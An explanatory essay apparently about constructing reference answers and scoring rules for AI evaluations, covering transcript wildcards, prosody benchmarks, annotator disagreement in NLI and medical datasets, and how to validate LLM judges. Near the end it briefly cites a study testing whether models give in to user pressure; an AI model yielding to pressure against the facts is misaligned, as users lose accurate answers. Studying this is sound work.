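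Sedukhin and Kostin store the alternatives inside a single reference. An annotator writes {fifteen|15} where either form will do and {well} where a word is optional, and the scoring program chooses the combination of options that gives the fewest errors. For unintelligible speech, the annotator writes a wildcard, which matches any sequence of words or none. They say almost every long recording has at least one such stretch. They also found that a recogniser trained on part of a Russian collection often learned that collection's labelling conventions, so its score improved more than its recognition did.

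This is the lenient standard applied to transcripts, and it has the same weakness. If a trolley rattles past while the nurse says the dose, the annotator may write "Give <*> milligrams", with the wildcard in place of the number. A recogniser then gets full marks whether it invents "fifty" or leaves a gap. The rule is reasonable for comparing recognisers, since nobody knows the right word, but on a ward the gap is much safer because it gives the assistant a reason to ask. Sedukhin and Kostin advise against the wildcard when the tester knows what the speaker said, for instance because the speaker read from a script or the tester added the noise later. Safety tests could use such recordings to measure how often a recogniser invents a dose.

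### What stress, pauses and intonation settle

Sound can also remove an ambiguity that exists on paper. Ma and colleagues give the example of "a green house", which means a glass building for plants if the speaker stresses "green" and a house of that colour if the speaker stresses "house". Linguists call the pitch, loudness and timing of speech its prosody.

Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated how much information prosody adds to the words. They trained some classifiers on recordings of single sentences and others on the text alone, then measured how much each reduced the uncertainty about a feature of the sentence. The sound gave more than ten times as much information as the text about whether the speaker was sarcastic and which emotion they expressed. It gave only 2.4 times as much about whether the sentence was a question, because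 word order often shows that too. The real gap may be narrower, because the text classifiers were small models from 2019 that saw no earlier sentences and, in the question task, no punctuation.

Prosody seems to matter much less for grammatical structure. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (Min, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) found that, in English conversations, how long each word lasted reduced uncertainty about how a sentence's words group together by 10.2 per cent. Once the model had the words themselves, neither word durations nor pauses added anything measurable. The paper suggests that this may be because ordinary talk rarely contains sentences that need a pause to make their structure clear, and the method may also miss small effects. A test of ordinary conversation could therefore overlook the problem, which is why researchers have built collections of sentences that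 do depend on prosody.

*StressTest*, by Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025), has 101 English sentences, each with two or three meanings that depend on the stress. "I didn't take *your* book" implies that the speaker took someone else's, while "I didn't take your *book*" implies that the speaker took something else. A professional actor recorded every version, 218 in total. A model receives one recording and chooses between two meanings, so guessing is right about 50 per cent of the time.

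| Listener | Correct on StressTest |
|---|---|
| People, individually | 92.6% |
| StresSLM, which the researchers trained for this task | 86.2% |
| Recogniser that marks stressed words, followed by GPT-4o | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the recording | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o-audio, from the recording | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni, from the recording | 64.6% |
| Five other speech models | 49.5–56.8% |

The weaker models mostly failed to detect the stress. Only 36 per cent of the words that Gemini 2.5 Pro named as stressed were stressed. When the researchers gave it the stressed words along with the recording, its score on the test rose to 97.2 per cent. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test also has only one speaker, who was acting. On a second set, with four speakers, people scored 89.6 per cent and Gemini scored 72.7 per cent.

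*DEBATE*, by Guo, Han and colleagues (2025), does something similar for Mandarin. Ten people each read 1,001 sentences that are ambiguous in writing, which produced 10,010 recordings. In 200 of the sentences, the meaning depends on how the speaker pronounces a character, in 401 on where the speaker pauses, and in 400 on stress. One sentence can mean either that the speaker has remembered something or that the speaker wants to get up. Three models again chose between two meanings.

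| What settles the meaning | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 58.6% | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| Pauses | 55.6% | 68.1% | 68.0% |
| Stress | 51.6% | 55.0% | 58.8% |

Three human volunteers, tested on a smaller sample, did better than the models on all three tasks. Guo and colleagues also ran an ordinary speech recogniser on the recordings, and it got only 1.9 per cent of characters wrong in the sentences that depend on stress. So a transcript can be almost perfect and still lack the information a listener needs to choose the right meaning.

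C³, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, tests conversation more broadly. Its 1,079 items in English and Chinese cover omitted words, pronouns and exchanges of several turns as well as ambiguity. The models must explain in their own words what an utterance means, or repeat it with the right pauses and intonation, so guessing helps little. On items where the ambiguity lies in the sound, ten models averaged 29.0 per cent in English, and the eight that support Chinese averaged 20.4 per cent. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview did best, with 53.5 and 29.7 per cent. These averages are based on only 66 items, and the researchers replaced most of the original voices with clean synthetic speech, so the scores don't reflect the effects of noise or accent.

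### Testing with transcripts and with recordings

A pipeline that passes on only the words can't do better than chance on most of StressTest. Of its 101 sentences, 85 have exactly two meanings and two recordings. Both recordings have the same transcript, so a language model that chooses the first meaning with probability p does so for both. It is right about one recording with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so it averages one correct answer out of two, however capable it is. Ma and colleagues left such pipelines out of their study for this reason. A pipeline can work if its recogniser marks the stressed words in the transcript, as the 83.4 per cent in the table above shows.

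Context can sometimes replace the missing sound. In *Knowing What to Stress* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 read a conversation and correctly predicted which word of the next sentence the speaker should stress 88.1 per cent of the time. A language model with the whole conversation may therefore infer the intended meaning from text. But it predicts what a speaker would normally stress, so it is likely to fail when the speaker stresses an unexpected word, for example to correct a mistake that nobody else has noticed.

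Transcripts can also lead a test designer to store the wrong answer. Suppose the nurse says "Give the second dose at eight?" with a rising pitch, to check a colleague's instruction. If the transcript omits the question mark, it reads the same as the order. A designer who sees only the transcript might store a scheduled dose as the correct output, or label the item ambiguous and expect the assistant to ask whether the nurse was giving an order. An assistant that recognises the question from the sound and answers it would fail either way. The rising pitch still doesn't show whether "eight" means morning or evening, so the designer has to check each ambiguity against the recording separately.

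Yosha and colleagues avoided this problem in StressTest by deciding what each sentence should mean before the actor recorded it. They had to infer the meanings in their second set from existing recordings, so they treat its results as secondary evidence. A hospital could likewise get a reliable record of the intended dose by asking nurses what they meant, but the intended dose is not always a fair reference answer. If the nurse meant fifteen but even a careful listener could not tell it from fifty, a recogniser that writes "fifteen" has only guessed correctly, and the assistant should have asked which number the nurse meant.

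## Building the reference answer when people disagree

Most test designers can't ask the speaker or writer what a sentence meant, so they ask several other people to label it and then combine the labels into one gold label. When the labels differ, the designer has to decide whether someone made a mistake or the sentence has more than one defensible label.

### From votes to a gold label

SNLI and MNLI are two widely used collections of premise-and-hypothesis pairs, in the same format as AmbiEnt. For each test item, five people chose between "entails", "contradicts" and "neutral", and the label with the most votes became the correct answer. In one SNLI item, the premise is that a person is gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Three people chose "entails" and two chose "neutral", so "entails" became the correct answer.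 A system that answers "neutral" scores zero on this item, the same as one that answers "contradicts", which nobody chose.

A file that holds only gold labels doesn't show whether a vote was unanimous or three to two, or why the minority voted as it did. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) therefore criticises majority voting for enforcing a consensus that hides the ambiguity in the data. It adds that a small group of annotators may not capture the full range of opinion.

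A majority vote among a few annotators can also pick a label that most annotators would not choose. Suppose that 60 per cent of all competent annotators would give an item one label and 40 per cent another. A vote of five annotators drawn at random will pick the minority's label 32 per cent of the time, and a vote of 25 will do so 15 per cent of the time. Some projects use two annotators and call in an adjudicator when they differ. If the adjudicator comes from the same population, this is equivalent to a vote of three and picks the minority's label 35 per cent of the time.

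Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, measured how often the majority label changes when more people vote. They took about 3,100 SNLI and MNLI items on which the original vote was three to two and collected 100 new labels for each. The new majority differed from the old one on 25.0 per cent of the SNLI items and 31.8 per cent of the MNLI items. In one item whose label changed, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the original five annotators voted three to two that she is listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose "neutral", because she may have the headphones on in silence. The extra votes corrected that label but left the parachute item unresolved, with the new annotators split 50 to 50.

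Nie and colleagues chose closely contested items, so these rates don't apply to the datasets as a whole. The changed labels amount to 3.8 per cent of the SNLI development set and 5.1 per cent of MNLI's.

### From noise to information

For a long time, researchers treated disagreement between annotators as noise. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, trace this habit to early language systems, which did narrow tasks such as finding names in a text. Developers assumed that each task had one correct answer that an expert could supply.

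In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) attacked the assumption. They listed seven "myths" of annotation and proposed "crowd truth", in which the spread of answers across many people represents the range of reasonable interpretations. They also claimed that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and closely tied to agreement. A tester can use their method without accepting that claim. The nurse who said "eight" meant a particular time, whatever a crowd would have guessed, but the crowd's votes show how likely a listener is to misunderstand her.

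In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement behaves like noise. If it does, ratings of an item should cluster around a single true value, more loosely when the item is hard. They had 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they fitted one model with a single peak and another that could have several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For most pairs, the two models did equally well. Where they differed, the model with several peaks was nearly always better, which means that separate groups of raters had settled on different answers. The disagreement also persisted when they collected more ratings or changed how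 much context the raters saw.

Nie and colleagues found that the best systems of 2020 were almost perfect on items that most of the 100 annotators labelled alike, but barely beat random guessing on the most contested ones. A benchmark's average score therefore depends partly on how many contested items it contains.

In 2022, Barbara Plank gave the name "human label variation" to disagreement between careful annotators that has valid reasons, which excludes slips such as clicking the wrong button. Xu and colleagues, who include Plank, now argue that dataset builders should preserve this variation for its own sake, because it reflects the diversity of human values. Their argument is strongest for questions of preference, such as which of two replies is more considerate. It applies less well to a drug order, where the speaker wants one particular thing. Forcing annotators to agree is still common,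 according to Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and call the habit a "consensus trap".

### Separating mistakes from real variation

A designer who keeps every label also keeps the annotators' mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a way to remove mistakes while keeping genuine disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 of the contested MNLI items, giving an item more than one label if they wished and writing a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the reasons for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error only if none of the annotators who had given it endorsed their own reason.

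In one example, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral", because the premise gives only the lowest price. One chose "entails" and another "contradicts", but both later rejected their own reasons, so the researchers counted those two labels as errors and only "neutral" as valid. "Contradicts" was less clearly an error, because two other annotators had accepted the reason given for it, that the price in the premise is in cents, not dollars.

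The table shows what happened to the labels overall. It gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

| Labels kept | Different labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All the original labels | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those that an annotator who gave them still endorsed | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators endorsed | 1.28 | 0.69 |

About 15 per cent of the different labels were errors by the researchers' definition, so some of the apparent variation was carelessness. But many items still had more than one label after both kinds of check. In conventional adjudication, annotators discuss an item until they agree on one label, and every other label counts as a mistake.

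The method depends on annotators judging their own readings fairly. The error count is too high if they give up reasonable readings after seeing more popular ones, and too low if they defend bad ones. The study also had only four annotators, all trained in computational linguistics.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, provide a statistical framework for finding out where disagreement comes from. They treat each label as a measurement that can go wrong in several ways. The chance that annotator i labels item j correctly in session t depends on the sum

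μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

Here μ_j stands for the item's true label, β_j for its difficulty, ρ_i for the annotator's lasting habits, and σ_ijt for passing conditions such as tiredness. On the ward, β_j would reflect the unclear "eight", ρ_i an annotator who never checks the chart, and σ_ijt a slip at the end of a long day. To allow for human label variation, Chew and colleagues replace μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is a stable difference in how annotator i interprets item j. For example, a night nurse may always take "eight" to mean eight in the morning.

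The researchers applied the framework to the VariErr data with two definitions of error. When an error meant a label that departed from the consensus, the odds of an error were 9.05 times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. When it meant a label that its own annotator later rejected, the odds were only 0.68 times as high. People who labelled ambiguous items often disagreed with the group but stood by their labels. The 9.05 figure is partly circular because the researchers used patterns in the same labels to identify the ambiguous items.

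Chew and colleagues also analysed who accepted whose reasons. On their statistical scale, the variance was 1.16 for differences in strictness between judges, 0.94 for differences between items, and 0.23 for particular pairs of annotators who tended to accept or reject each other's reasons. They conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared one. The figures are more mixed, since the items matter almost as much as the judges, and a strict judge doesn't necessarily read a sentence differently from a lenient one. They also acknowledge that two annotators may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

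In practice, the framework helps a designer decide where to spend money. If most of the variation comes from the items, the designer should rewrite them and improve the instructions. If most of it comes from the annotators, the designer should keep everyone's labels and ask the same people to label some items twice.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Real disagreement limits how well any system can score. Suppose that a share p_k of experts would give an item the label k. Two experts drawn at random both give label k with probability p_k × p_k, so the probability that they match on any label is the sum of the squares,

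p_1² + p_2² + … = Σ p_k².

A system that always gives label k matches a randomly drawn expert with probability p_k, the share of experts who chose k. If the system instead gives each label k with probability q_k, it matches with probability Σ q_k p_k. That is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't be larger than the largest share, max p_k.

When doctors split 60/40 between two answers, two doctors picked at random agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A system that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly picked doctor with probability 0.60, the highest any system can reach. This higher score doesn't show that the system is better than the doctors, because it comes only from never giving the minority's answer, which may be the right one.

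For tests that store a majority vote instead of one expert's answer, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, assume that another expert matches the majority with a probability equal to the majority's share. If three of five doctors agree, a sixth should match them 60 per cent of the time. The chance that this doctor matches the majority on at least 80 of 100 such items is about 1 in 60,000. With a majority of 90 per cent, the chance rises to about 99 per cent.

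Five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-rays for nine findings. Three other radiologists averaged 63 per cent accuracy on findings where the five had split three to two, close to the predicted 60, and 95 per cent where the five were unanimous.

Elangovan and colleagues also say that no classifier can be expected to score above 60 per cent on the split items, which is too strong. A system may learn which label most experts favour and give it every time. If the true split is 60/40 and the stored label is the majority vote of five experts, such a system would match the stored label 68 per cent of the time, because the vote would favour the minority's label the other 32 per cent. Richie and colleagues found models that scored 67 on contested items where people scored 57. Elangovan and colleagues reply that chance could produce such a result, but their formula doesn't exclude a real advantage.

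They are more persuasive about comparisons between systems and people. The table shows accuracy at detecting medical devices, such as tubes, on the chest X-rays. The models, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3, date from late 2025.

| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Three other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Four to one | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
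| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models seem almost as good as the radiologists on the X-rays that divided the experts, but they are 26 points worse on those where the answer is clear. For an enlarged heart, the difference doesn't show in the average over all 500 X-rays. Gemini 3 had an F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms, of 0.66, and the radiologists had 0.68. On the unanimous X-rays, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70, though only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever experts score poorly.

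The ranking of models can also change with how much people agree. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested models on 300 German TikTok posts. People agreed on which posts were political, and the largest models were among the best at recognising them. But when the question was whether a post was intolerant, on which people disagreed, medium-sized models predicted the split in human votes more accurately than the largest ones.

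### Why doctors disagree

Expert disagreement is common in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists gave the reference diagnosis for 75.3 per cent of breast biopsies, but only 48 per cent of those with atypia, a borderline condition. In another study it cites, pathologists who saw the same atypia slide twice repeated their diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. Psychiatrists using standard criteria for major depression reached a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of just 0.28.

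Borgohain and Mariathas studied HealthBench, a large test of how well language models answer health questions. Physicians read a conversation and a model's response, and decided whether the response met a written criterion. The dataset contains 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases.

Nearly all the cases had just two graders, so this figure gives a rough range for the highest rate at which a system could match a randomly chosen physician. That limit would be 77.5 per cent if all the disagreement came from cases that divide physicians evenly, and about 87 per cent if every case divided them to the same degree.

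To look for causes, Borgohain and Mariathas used tags that a separate panel of physicians had given to some of the conversations.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are the share of conversations with disagreement divided by the share without it. For conversations with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, the odds are 0.280 / 0.720 = 0.39, and for those with no uncertainty they are 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15. The odds ratio is about 2.55.

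So physicians disagreed much more when the conversation left something out, but no more than usual when medicine had no firm answer. The second result is less surprising given that the physicians were grading a response, not making a diagnosis. Two physicians can agree that a response explains an open question properly even if they hold different views on the question.

These tags explain only about 3.4 per cent of the variation in disagreement. The medical specialty of the question made almost no difference, and a computer analysis of the text predicted disagreement no better than chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the judgements themselves, the identity of the physician accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variance and the choice of criterion for 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent was specific to the case. Because the model had no separate term for the quality of the response,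 that figure includes variation between good and bad responses that both physicians graded alike, so not all of it is disagreement.

Part of the remainder may come from individual physicians judging the same case differently at different times, as the pathologists did when they changed their diagnoses. HealthBench can't show how much, since no physician graded the same case twice.

### Scoring a medical system against several experts

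A tester who expects experts to differ can compare a system with all of them. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, had seven physicians read 360 conversations between a patient and a doctor, and suggest three diagnoses for each. They then asked language models to do the same. Their averaged score is

(average match between the model and each physician) / (average match between pairs of physicians).

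A score above 1 means the model is closer to the physicians, on average, than they are to each other. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest and was about as consistent with the physicians as they were with each other, though its lead over GPT-4o was too small to matter.

This measure is fairer than a comparison with one doctor's answers, but it favours conventional opinions. In the 60/40 example, where each physician gives one diagnosis, a system that always gives the majority diagnosis scores 0.60 / 0.52 = 1.15. The researchers also use an "optimistic" score, which divides the model's best match with any physician by the worst match between any two physicians. One physician with unusual opinions would make that test much easier to pass.

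The scores also depend on a program that decides whether two diagnoses are the same. It was right on 98 per cent of a set of test pairs. But one of the examples of how it works matches pelvic inflammatory disease with interstitial cystitis, which are different illnesses and need different treatment.

### Whether better guidelines can restore a single answer

Some researchers believe that poor instructions cause much of this disagreement and that a stricter procedure would remove it. In 2005, soon after the inference task appeared, Zaenen and colleagues argued for precise rules on how much background knowledge annotators could use and on the difference between what a sentence entails and what it merely suggests. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that annotators should judge naturally, because a useful system has to draw the conclusions that people draw in practice. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski,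 who describe this dispute, note that most later datasets followed Manning. The SNLI and MNLI annotators therefore worked under light instructions, so their disagreement doesn't show how much strict instructions could remove.

There is some evidence for the stricter approach. A second look at VariErr exposed real mistakes, and most of the disagreement in AmbiEnt disappeared when the researchers made the sentences explicit. In HealthBench, if better-written medical conversations cut the disagreement rate in the last row of the table from 28.0 to 13.2 per cent, they would eliminate about 500 of the table's roughly 1,640 disagreements, or nearly a third. That assumes the gaps in the conversations caused the extra disagreement, which nobody has tested by filling them in.

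Clearer rules for the graders seem to help less. Differences between the criteria explained only 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of the variation in whether the physicians disagreed, so rewording the worst criteria would probably not prevent much disagreement. Rules about logical words may not help much either. Choi's *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) found that negation, quantifiers such as "every" and similar features explained only a few per cent of the variation in disagreement among Nie and colleagues' 100 annotators.

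More evidence doesn't always produce agreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used SNLI items whose premises were originally photo captions. Five people judged each of 225 hypotheses, first from the caption and later from the photograph. Disagreement fell on 63 items but rose on 85. Where people split three to two, they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 6, so most weren't simply guessing. However, the photograph replaced the caption instead of supplementing it, and a photograph can leave open questions that the caption settled. Telling annotators the one fact they lack might work better.

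Adjudication always produces a single label, even if there was no single correct answer. Elangovan and colleagues advise treating the adjudicator's label as just one more expert opinion, since another adjudicator might have decided differently. This is too pessimistic if the adjudicator has better information, such as a later biopsy or a conversation with the patient. Otherwise, a test designer can follow Xu and colleagues' recommendation to imitate courts, which must issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions with it. The test file can store the chosen answer together with every vote and the reasons for it.

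Guidelines can also produce agreement on the wrong answer. Suppose the hospital tells its annotators that a time without "a.m." or "p.m." means the next time the clock shows that hour. Every annotator will then store 8 p.m. for the nurse's instruction. But if the nurse doesn't know the rule and meant the morning, the gold label is wrong. To prevent this, the hospital would also have to teach the rule to its nurses, and once they all followed it, "eight" would no longer be ambiguous on that ward.

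## Scoring an output when several answers are acceptable

When a test file records every rater's vote or several acceptable answers, developers still need a rule for turning an output into a score. Most count matches with the majority's answer, which discards the extra information. Other rules use more of it, but they require different data from the raters and can rank the same systems in the opposite order. When an LLM grades the outputs, the developer must also choose a rule for testing that LLM as a judge.

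### Four scoring rules

Suppose the hospital asks raters whether each of its assistant's responses was appropriate, with "Yes" and "No" as the options. It can use a forced-choice question, where raters pick the one option that fits best, or a response-set question, where they mark every option that could reasonably apply, including both if they see a case for each.

For each option k, let h_k be the share of people who pick it when they must choose only one, and H_k the share who include it in their response set. The values of h_k add up to 1, but those of H_k can add up to more. Let m_k and M_k be the corresponding shares of ratings from an LLM judge that rates the same response many times.

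| Rule | Score for one item | Best score | Ratings needed from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority match | 1 if the option with the largest m_k also has the largest h_k, otherwise 0 | 1 | Forced choices |
| KL divergence | Σ h_k ln(h_k / m_k) | 0 | Forced choices |
| Membership | 1 if the judge's answer k has H_k ≥ τ, otherwise 0 | 1 | Response sets |
| Squared error | Σ (H_k − M_k)² | 0 | Response sets |

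Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared rules for scoring an LLM judge against people's answers in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. The same rules work for any system that chooses from a fixed list of options. The most common is majority match, which checks whether the judge chose the answer most people gave. Kappa and similar measures correct for chance agreement but usually use the same majority labels. KL divergence measures how far the judge's distribution of answers is from people's. It heavily penalises a judge that rarely gives an answer many people give, and becomes infinite if the judge never gives it.

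Membership applies the lenient standard, but raters vote on which answers are acceptable instead of the designer listing the readings. An answer counts as acceptable if the share of raters who endorse it is at least the threshold τ. Squared error compares the endorsement rates directly, without a threshold.

### What forced choices leave out

Two of the hospital's items show why it matters whether raters must choose one answer or may accept both. In item A, a nurse asks about a dose and the assistant replies, "Check the chart." Asked whether this is appropriate, 60 per cent of raters say "Yes" and 40 per cent say "No", and none sees a case for the other answer. In item B, the nurse says "Give the second dose at eight" and the assistant schedules it for 8 pm. Every rater notices that this is right on one reading and wrong on the other, so they all accept both "Yes" and "No". When forced to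 choose, 60 per cent pick "Yes", the same share as in item A.

| | Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Pick Yes when forced | Endorse Yes | Endorse No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Item B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 1 | 1 |

The forced choices are identical, although the raters disagree completely about item A and agree completely about item B. Guerdan and colleagues describe how this happens with the equation

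O = F(Eθ).

Here θ lists the share of raters who would settle on each response set if they thought carefully. With the sets in the order "only Yes", "only No" and "both", θ is (0.6, 0.4, 0) for item A and (0, 0, 1) for item B. The error table E gives the probability that a rater whose considered view is one set will report another. F gives the probability that a rater with a particular set will pick each option when forced to choose one. O lists the resulting shares h_k that the tester sees.

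In this example, F is the same for both items:

| Option picked | Accepts only Yes | Accepts only No | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

If nobody makes a mistake, E leaves θ unchanged. The share of raters who pick "Yes" is then 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.6 for item A, and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for item B. Suppose instead that one rater in ten overlooks the morning reading in item B and accepts only "Yes". Eθ becomes (0.1, 0, 0.9), and the share who pick "Yes" rises to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64. The tester can't tell from 0.64 alone that anyone made a mistake.

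Nor can the tester work backwards from O to θ, even with no errors and perfect knowledge of F. Let t be the share of raters who accept both answers. Any response sets of the form

θ = (0.6 − 0.6t, 0.4 − 0.4t, t)

produce a 60/40 split. Item A has t = 0, item B has t = 1, and every value in between fits equally well. Hiring more raters would measure the split more precisely but reveal nothing about t.

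Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, forced choices determine θ only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that each possible response set contains just one option. When a set contains two, its column in F is a mixture of the columns for the single options, so raters who all accept both answers can produce the same distribution of forced choices as raters who are divided between them. Adding a "Maybe" option and telling raters to pick it whenever both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable solves this problem. Item A would still split 60/40, but everyone would answer "Maybe" to item B.

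Without that option, the choice of scoring rule can change which judge scores better. Two hypothetical LLM judges, Wide and Narrow, illustrate this. Wide always accepts both answers and picks "No" 80 per cent of the time when forced to choose one. Narrow accepts only "Yes" in 60 per cent of its runs and only "No" in the other 40 per cent. The table gives their scores with τ set at 0.5.

| Rule | Item A: Wide | Item A: Narrow | Item B: Wide | Item B: Narrow |
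|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority match (higher is better) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Membership (higher is better) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error (lower is better) | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |

On item B, Wide shares the raters' view exactly, yet both rules based on forced choices score Narrow higher. Membership, which here uses the answer each judge picks most often, gives the two judges equal scores. Only squared error scores Wide higher. Guerdan and colleagues show that such reversals are always possible unless one rule's score rises whenever the other's does.

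### Choosing an LLM judge

An LLM judge can rate thousands of outputs, so developers check it on a smaller set that people have also rated. They usually reduce the human ratings to majority labels and choose the judge that matches those labels most often. Guerdan and colleagues tested how well this method chooses judges for two jobs. In content filtering, the judge decides whether to allow or suppress each output. In prevalence estimation, it estimates how many outputs have a property such as toxicity.

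For both jobs, Guerdan and colleagues count an output as toxic if the share of raters who endorse "toxic" reaches τ. Forced choices can put an output on the wrong side of this threshold. Suppose that 40 per cent of raters pick "toxic" when forced, and that 30 per cent of the others would also have marked "toxic" as reasonable. The endorsement rate is then 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. With τ at 0.5, the filter should suppress the output, but it would allow it if it used the forced-choice rate of 0.4. Guerdan and colleagues write β for the chance that a rater who picked the negative option would also accept the positive one, which is 30 per cent in this example.

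*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) covers nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including SNLI, MNLI, and ratings of news summaries and chat replies. The judge selected by the usual method performed up to 31 per cent worse than the one selected with response sets. In the first version of the study, which used five commercial models to rate the toxicity of online comments, the shortfall was 34 per cent.

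In a preprint of the expanded study, eight models each rated every item ten times as a forced choice and ten times with response sets, which let Guerdan and colleagues estimate β for each model. For the fluency of news summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Two models could therefore mark the same ratings as reasonable and still give different answers when forced to choose.

The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers calculated what the human raters' response sets would have been under a range of values of β. Majority match and kappa often selected poor judges even when β was small. KL divergence did nearly as well as squared error until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3, above which squared error was clearly better.

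On SNLI, the judge chosen using kappa was also the best at estimating prevalence. On the fluency task, however, the judge chosen using one form of KL divergence was GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet most accurately estimated how many summaries were fluent. This choice added 28 percentage points to the error.

KL divergence gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. The preprint recommends putting the human ratings first, as in the formula above, but according to a caption in its appendix, this order performed poorly and the reverse performed well. A tester who has only forced-choice data should try both orders on some items with known response sets before relying on either.

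These experiments give strong evidence that models differ in how they handle a forced choice, since the researchers measured that directly. The evidence about people is weaker, because the researchers had to construct their response sets. Squared error also had an advantage, because it measures distance from the same endorsement rates that determined the correct decisions. The models named in the preprint are now old, but the problem with items A and B doesn't depend on the model.

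Guerdan and colleagues suggest a method that needs few new ratings when a developer already has forced choices. People rate 100 to 200 extra items both by picking one option and by marking every option they accept. The developer uses these ratings to estimate how often someone who picks one option would also accept another, then applies those rates to the whole dataset. In the experiments, judges selected with the estimated rates were almost as good as those selected with the exact rates.

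The method assumes that the rates are the same for every item, and the researchers built their human response sets on the same assumption. Suppose that half of a dataset resembles item A and half item B. Across the dataset, half of the people who pick either answer would also accept the other. The correction therefore gives every item endorsement rates of 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.7 for "No". These rates are correct as averages but wrong for every item, which matters because a filter is applied to one item at a time.

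Collecting response sets for every item avoids this problem but may take more effort, although with two options raters may find it easier to mark both than to struggle to choose one. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, too many to estimate from eight ratings per summary, so the researchers reduced the summary scores to two categories. Each item also needs several ratings, since Guerdan and colleagues found that every rule selected poor judges when items had only one to three ratings.

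Their first recommendation is therefore to specify the task fully whenever possible. In their simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three per item on an underspecified one. But someone has to decide what the clearer instructions should say. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the grading instructions for three benchmarks without seeing any human labels. Five LLM judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. If a model decides by itself what "appropriate" means, the judges may all apply the same definition and still give nurses the wrong answer.

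### How recent studies check their judges

Many evaluations published in 2026 still compare LLM judges with single human labels. The agreement they report depends heavily on how they handle contested items. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a test of whether models give in to pressure from users, had four people label 48 responses as correct, incorrect or erroneous. Its main analysis uses the 38 responses that the generation limit did not cut short.

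| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Annotators with one another | 0.63 |
| Judge with the annotators' majority label | 0.70 |
| Judge with their unanimous label | 0.93 |

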